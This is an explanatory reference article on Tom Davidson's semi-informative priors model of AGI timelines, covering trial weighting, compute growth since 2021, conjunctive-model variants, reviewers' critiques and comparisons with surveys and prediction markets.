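Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, measured by growth in French GDP per person, and sets the average year since 1956 to one trial. Counting every ancient year in full would make AGI look extremely unlikely, and would assume that a year in the Bronze Age had the same chance of producing AGI as a year today. With Davidson's weighting, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to only 139 trials. Weighting by world population gives 168, and weighting by world economic growth gives 220. Adding 139 early failures to a first-trial probability of 1/100 is the same as starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/239.

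With a 1956 start, the calendar-year forecast can't exceed 20%, however high the first-trial probability. The same cap holds for researcher-years if they grow at a constant rate, whatever that rate is. With $k$ trials a year and a first-trial probability of $1/N$, the forecast is $16k/(N-1+80k)$. Faster growth raises $k$, which puts more trials into the next sixteen years but also means that more have already failed. As $k$ grows, $N-1$ matters less and the forecast approaches $16k/80k$, or 20%.

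A forecast above 20% requires either a later start or growth that speeds up. Starting in 2000 raises the limit to 16/36, or 44%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and the number of researchers growing at 16% a year, the later start raises the researcher-year forecast from 15% to 25%. A forecast based on computation can exceed 20% even with a 1956 start, because under Davidson's $100 billion assumption, training runs grow faster after 2020 than they did on average before.

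### The final mixture

Davidson combines the three units with a hyperprior that gives them equal starting weights in his central case. Calendar years require the least speculation, but researcher-years and computation use more information, and he finds these two considerations about equally persuasive.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
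| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Annual growth in researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

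The high case also starts the calendar-year and researcher-year counts in 2000. Davidson regards the low and high cases as quite extreme because each pushes several independent inputs in the same direction.

The central forecast of 8% (7.5% before rounding) depends heavily on the evolutionary anchor. Of the 30% starting weight on computation, 15% goes to the evolutionary anchor, 10% to the lifetime anchor and 5% to the exchange-rate method. Recalculating from these inputs shows that the evolutionary anchor supplies nearly 40% of the final probability. If all 30% went to the exchange-rate method instead, the central forecast would be a little under 6%. The biological estimates therefore account for a good part of the difference between the calendar-year 4% and the final 8%.

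### What has happened to the inputs since

Training runs have grown much faster than Davidson assumed. His low spending assumption, $100 million, implies a largest run of about $6.5\times10^{26}$ operations in 2036. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about $5\times10^{26}$, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly $10^{27}$, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Training compute therefore passed the low assumption for 2036 ten years early. Spending has also passed $100 million. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data to put the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

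Even the $100 billion assumption requires training runs to grow only about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Stanford's 2025 AI Index has a similar figure, a doubling every five months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).

These numbers can be used directly in the evolutionary anchor. If the largest training run used $10^{27}$ operations, it would be 6 orders of magnitude past the start, compared with 2.5 for GPT-3. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 depends on how much larger training runs become. The figures below are this reference's calculations, not Davidson's.

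| Growth of the largest run, 2027 to 2036 | Further orders of magnitude | AGI by 2036, evolutionary anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold every year | 7.0 | 21% |
| Fivefold in 2027, then a third slower | 4.9 | 16% |
| Half the recent pace throughout | 3.5 | 12% |
| Up to the level implied by Davidson's $100 billion run | 2.8 | 10% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

("Slower" and "half" refer to orders of magnitude per year.)

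The 3.5 orders of magnitude of failure since GPT-3 have little effect, because they only raise the denominator from 22.5 to 26 before any future growth. Future growth matters far more, and the top row is not realistic. If prices keep falling at the rate Davidson assumed, another seven orders of magnitude would make a single run cost more than $100 trillion, about what the world economy produces in a year. Growth may slow much sooner. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't make up for it with more chips. The second row shows the effect of losing that third.

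The bottom row shows a weakness in counting only record training runs as trials. If the largest run never grew again, there would be no more trials, and the model would assign no chance to AGI, however much researchers improved their algorithms.

A slowdown lowers the researcher-year forecast less. If the number of AI researchers had stopped growing in 2020, they would still have added to the cumulative total every year, though by a shrinking percentage. By the same method, the forecast for 2036 would have fallen from 8% to just under 5%. Davidson's growth figures for researchers stop at 2019, and they count only people. In a footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition on how long such growth can last, he allows that AI systems might add to the effective number of researchers. If they do, research effort could keep growing after the number of human researchers levels off.

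## Whether the number can support a forecast

Taken literally, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means that the researchers at Dartmouth had one chance in 300 of building AGI within a year. Davidson doesn't believe this, and he lists among the framework's limitations the fact that AGI could never have arrived in the first three years of effort. Whether the forecast for 2036 still holds depends on what the number represents.

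### What "first trial" means

One online critic of the framework is willing to treat AI research as a series of attempts, but doubts that any of them is clearly the first. Even if one were, the critic sees no reason to infer anything about later attempts from its chance of success, so on this view the forecast is uninformative.

Davidson chose his number by working backwards from the chance of success over the first 50 or 100 years of effort, so nobody has to estimate the chance of success in 1957 directly. The figure of 1/300 is shorthand for a 25% chance in a century and a median wait of roughly 300 years, neither of which depends on the length of a trial. "Median wait" would have been a better name for the input, since the first-year chance is the part of the model that fits history worst.

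This reply rescues the number by giving up the story about trials. In an appendix, Davidson drops the story altogether and treats the model as a direct statement of how likely each year looked from 1956. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI arrives in year $n$ is

$$P(n)=\frac{N-1}{(N+n-2)(N+n-1)}.$$

For $N=300$ this starts at 0.33% in 1957 and falls to 0.23% by 2021. The formula doesn't require research to consist of separate trials. But Davidson admits that without the trials there is no particular reason to choose this family of curves over any other, so he needs to show that other sensible curves would give much the same forecast.

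### Research that builds on earlier research

The obvious alternative is a chance of success per attempt that starts near zero and rises. The same critic uses the electric light as an example. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on it for centuries without success. By the early nineteenth century there were arc lamps and short-lived incandescent ones, and the first patent for an incandescent bulb came about forty years before Edison's. A constant chance per attempt describes Edison's trials of one plant fibre after another fairly well, but it describes the whole history poorly, because early attempts had almost no chance and later ones depended on what earlier researchers had learned.

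Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic, and discusses it at greatest length in a reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two philosophers who reviewed the report. One fix is to start counting in 1966, on the assumption that AGI had no chance of being developed in the first ten years. This moves the calendar-year forecast only from 4.2% to 4.3%. The fix is crude because it makes the chance jump from zero to its full value in 1966.

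His better answer is a conjunctive model, in which AGI requires several separate achievements. Suppose there are two, and completing one gives no evidence of how hard the other is. Each has its own first-trial probability and its own count of failures. To keep the chance of AGI within a century at about 25%, each achievement must have a chance of about 50% over that century, so the first-trial probability for each is 1/100. The chance of completing both in the first year is then only 1/10,000.

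By 2020, each part is 39% likely to be complete, which makes it 15.4% likely that both are. By 2036 those figures are 45% and 20.0%. All anyone knows in 2020 is that at least one part is missing, so the forecast is

$$\frac{0.200-0.154}{1-0.154}\approx 5.4\%.$$

With a hundred parts, the probability is 6.9%. Adding parts raises it because the model keeps the chance over the whole century at 25% but moves much of that chance from the 1950s and 1960s into later decades. If you think the extra parts make AGI harder overall, you would have to lower the 25% separately. Davidson says he had already allowed for this when he chose 1/300.

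A sequential model also requires the steps to come in order, with at most one per trial. There is no simple formula, so Davidson ran simulations. With ten steps, the sequential model's annual chance of AGI stays low for longer than the original model's, then overtakes it after about fifty years. By then the two chances are within a factor of about two of each other.

They agree because the model includes no information about how far along the field is. By this reference's calculation, the two-part version gives a 56% chance that only one part was left in 2020 and a 44% chance that both were. AGI has an 8.9% chance of arriving by 2036 if one part was left, and a 0.8% chance if both were. Nearly all of the overall 5.4% chance therefore comes from the possibility that only one part was left.

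Someone who knows how many parts remain can therefore reach a very different forecast, even from an optimistic starting point. Under Laplace's rule, a part that has not been completed after 64 years of effort has a 20% chance of being completed by 2036. Davidson calculates that if three independent parts remain, the chance of completing all of them by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The chance of completing all three by 2120 is still 22%, so the argument mainly counts against AGI arriving soon.

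The argument also depends heavily on the parts being independent. The 0.8% would be the same if AGI had a thousand parts and researchers had already completed 997 of them, because the model doesn't treat the ease of those parts as evidence about the last three. If the three were so closely linked that solving one meant solving all, the probability would go back to 20%. A sceptic who argues for the low number has to name the missing parts and explain why progress on one wouldn't help with the rest. That takes knowledge of AI, which Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't have.

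Another academic reviewer thought the report paid too little attention to change over time. If AGI takes three breakthroughs, the reviewer wanted the forecaster to recalculate after each one. Politics might also intervene, since a government could turn against AI research, or one country could attack another that seemed about to get AGI first. The reviewer expected that ten clever people in a room would think of more such factors, and wanted the model to allow for those nobody had thought of.

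### How far the shape of the curve matters

Davidson expects that any other reasonable distribution would change the forecast for 2020 to 2036 by less than a factor of two. He argues that the forecast depends mostly on how hard AGI looked at the outset, how much the failures count, and how fast research inputs grow. Once those are fixed, the choice of distribution makes little difference. He allows one exception, a model that treats those sixteen years as special, but doesn't think anyone in 1956 had grounds for that.

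Some checks support him. If failures never lowered the estimate at all, a first-trial probability of 1/100 would give 15% instead of 8.9%, and lower ones would change by less. He also lists distributions he hadn't tried, including the log-normal, a bell curve over orders of magnitude. A log-normal with the same 25% chance in a century and the same median of 299 years gives 4.5%. Shorten the median to 150 years, keeping the 25%, and it gives 7.6%. (Both log-normal figures are this reference's calculations.)

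All of these comparisons fix either the first-year chance or the chance over a century. The choice of a century matters a great deal. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson complains about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, where readers have to dig for them. The hundred-year period is a good example of such an assumption. The table shows the results of matching the models over five hundred years instead. Those rows are this reference's calculations, by the same method.

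| Model | Forecast for 2036, starting from 1/300 | Forecast for 2036, starting from 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Two parts, same chance over 100 years | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| A hundred parts, same chance over 100 years | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Two parts, same chance over 500 years | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| A hundred parts, same chance over 500 years | 2.9% | 0.1% |

The bottom right figure is about a fifteenth of the one-part forecast. Davidson recognizes that a forecast can get this low if one believes AGI is so hard, and has so many independent parts, that a century of work had almost no chance of producing it (about 0.5% here). He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident of this given what other fields have achieved in a century, but he gives it some weight by raising the probability that AGI is impossible.

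The factor of two is a fair estimate only for people who agree about the first hundred years. Sceptics and optimists usually disagree about those years. Davidson says the argument isn't watertight.

### Six more years without AGI

Suppose AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026. There will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the calendar-year forecast becomes

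$$\frac{10}{299+70+10}\approx 2.6\%,$$

down from 4.2%. This is this reference's calculation. Davidson did a similar one in 2021 for readers who thought they could already rule out AGI in the next few years: if there is none by 2025, his central forecast for 2036 drops from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The fall to 2.6% comes almost entirely from there being fewer years left, not from a revised estimate of how hard AGI is. The denominator is 379 both before and after. The chance of AGI within the next sixteen years is still 4.2% when counted from 2026 instead of 2020. The model counts the six years in between only as years without AGI, so the rapid progress in AI during them does not affect the forecast.

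Other forecasters came to expect AGI sooner over those years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation. The markets and the computation models now have central estimates in the 2030s. Some well-informed forecasters, including leaders of the top AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before.

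Davidson's central forecast is far outside that range. It gives AGI only a 20% chance by 2100, so its median falls after 2100. Different definitions explain some of the gap. Sarma and colleagues mostly mean systems that can do most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than Davidson's definition of virtually any cognitive task at no more than human cost. The wording of a question can also change the forecast greatly. The researchers who gave 2047 for outperforming humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But even they gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, while Davidson's model gives AGI itself only a 20% chance by 2100.

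The main reason for the gap is that the surveyed researchers could use what they knew about AI and the isolated forecaster couldn't. Davidson meant people to update his result using such knowledge. In 2021 he thought this evidence was mixed. The best systems still seemed a long way from AGI, which made it less likely to arrive in the next few years. Expert surveys and his colleague Cotra's work on computation suggested somewhat higher probabilities than his own. Economic history could support a lower or a higher probability, since US income per person had grown steadily for 150 years but some models of long-run world growth predicted a sharp acceleration.

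How much the prior still matters depends on how strong you think the newer evidence is. If that evidence is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, Bayes' rule makes the odds of AGI by 2036 ten times as high. The table applies factors of ten and a hundred, chosen only for illustration, to the calendar-year forecasts.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, if absent at the end of 2026 | After evidence with a factor of 10 | After evidence with a factor of 100 |
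|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 37% | 86% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 21% | 73% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 8.6% | 48% |

So even after strong evidence, two people who agree about everything that has happened in AI can end up at 48% and 86% because they started from different ends of Davidson's range. You can also work backward from a forecast to the strength of evidence it requires. With calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2047 is 5.4%. To reach the survey's even odds, the evidence must multiply the odds by about eighteen. Someone who accepts both the prior and the survey's date, and treats the two milestones as the same, is claiming that the evidence from AI research is about that strong.

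A prior isn't worth estimating once the direct evidence is good enough. Davidson's example is the next iPhone, where nobody needs a base rate once the company has announced the release date. Nor do we need one when we can measure what fraction of the way to a goal we have come and how fast we are moving, as with the number of transistors on a chip. AGI forecasting doesn't yet have evidence this good. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against, and that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years because AI systems reach the top scores. This is a decent reason to keep using a prior, though a weaker one for someone who thinks the direct evidence is now overwhelming.

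### Acting on the forecast

In an online debate about forecasts by Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, one critic suspected that funders were giving this prior far too much weight, but called this picture of funders very crude. The critic argued that if the method works for AGI, it should also have worked for the Turing test, another famous goal of the field, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In the critic's view, the method had failed badly to predict how soon AI would pass the test.

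"Failed badly" is too harsh. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a goal set in 1956 has a 19% chance of success within 70 years, so a success in that time is mildly surprising. But if the critic is right that AI has passed the Turing test, and that the test belongs in the same class as AGI, this is strong evidence about which first-trial probability to use. Success within 70 years had a 41% chance at 1/100 and only 6.5% at 1/1000, which favours the higher number by about six to one. The 64 years without AGI favoured the lower one by only about one and a half to one, so a single comparable success would outweigh all those failures. It is hard to decide which goals are comparable, though, and a forecaster who picks the Turing test because AI passed it is choosing the evidence to fit the answer.

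The little evidence available doesn't suggest that funders simply adopted Davidson's dates. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, an online forum thread, recalls that around 2020 Open Philanthropy's overall view was closest to a median of about thirty years, which matched Cotra's report on biological anchors. The participant remembers the semi-informative prior giving significantly longer timelines, and a compute-centric model, which Davidson went on to develop, giving significantly shorter ones. This is one person's memory, and the prior could still have moved some people's estimates to later dates.

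The reviewer who worried about changes over time also doubted that a single probability is the right thing to give a funder. They called the report the most serious attempt they had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. Their main objection was that heads gets a probability of one half whether you know a coin is fair or know nothing about it, so the number alone doesn't show which is the case. Davidson's final 8% is an average over several versions of the model, and it doesn't show how much their results differ. The reviewer would have kept the versions separate, given each a weight, and chosen the action that keeps the largest weighted regret small.

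In his reply, Davidson agreed that averaging is safe only for someone who wants to maximise expected value, and gave an example. Suppose investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Only one of five equally plausible forecasts implies that AGI is near. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, so a funder who maximises expected value would not invest. But not investing is worse than investing by 2 if that one forecast is right, while investing is worse by only 1 if any of the other four is right. A funder who wants to minimise the worst possible regret would therefore invest.
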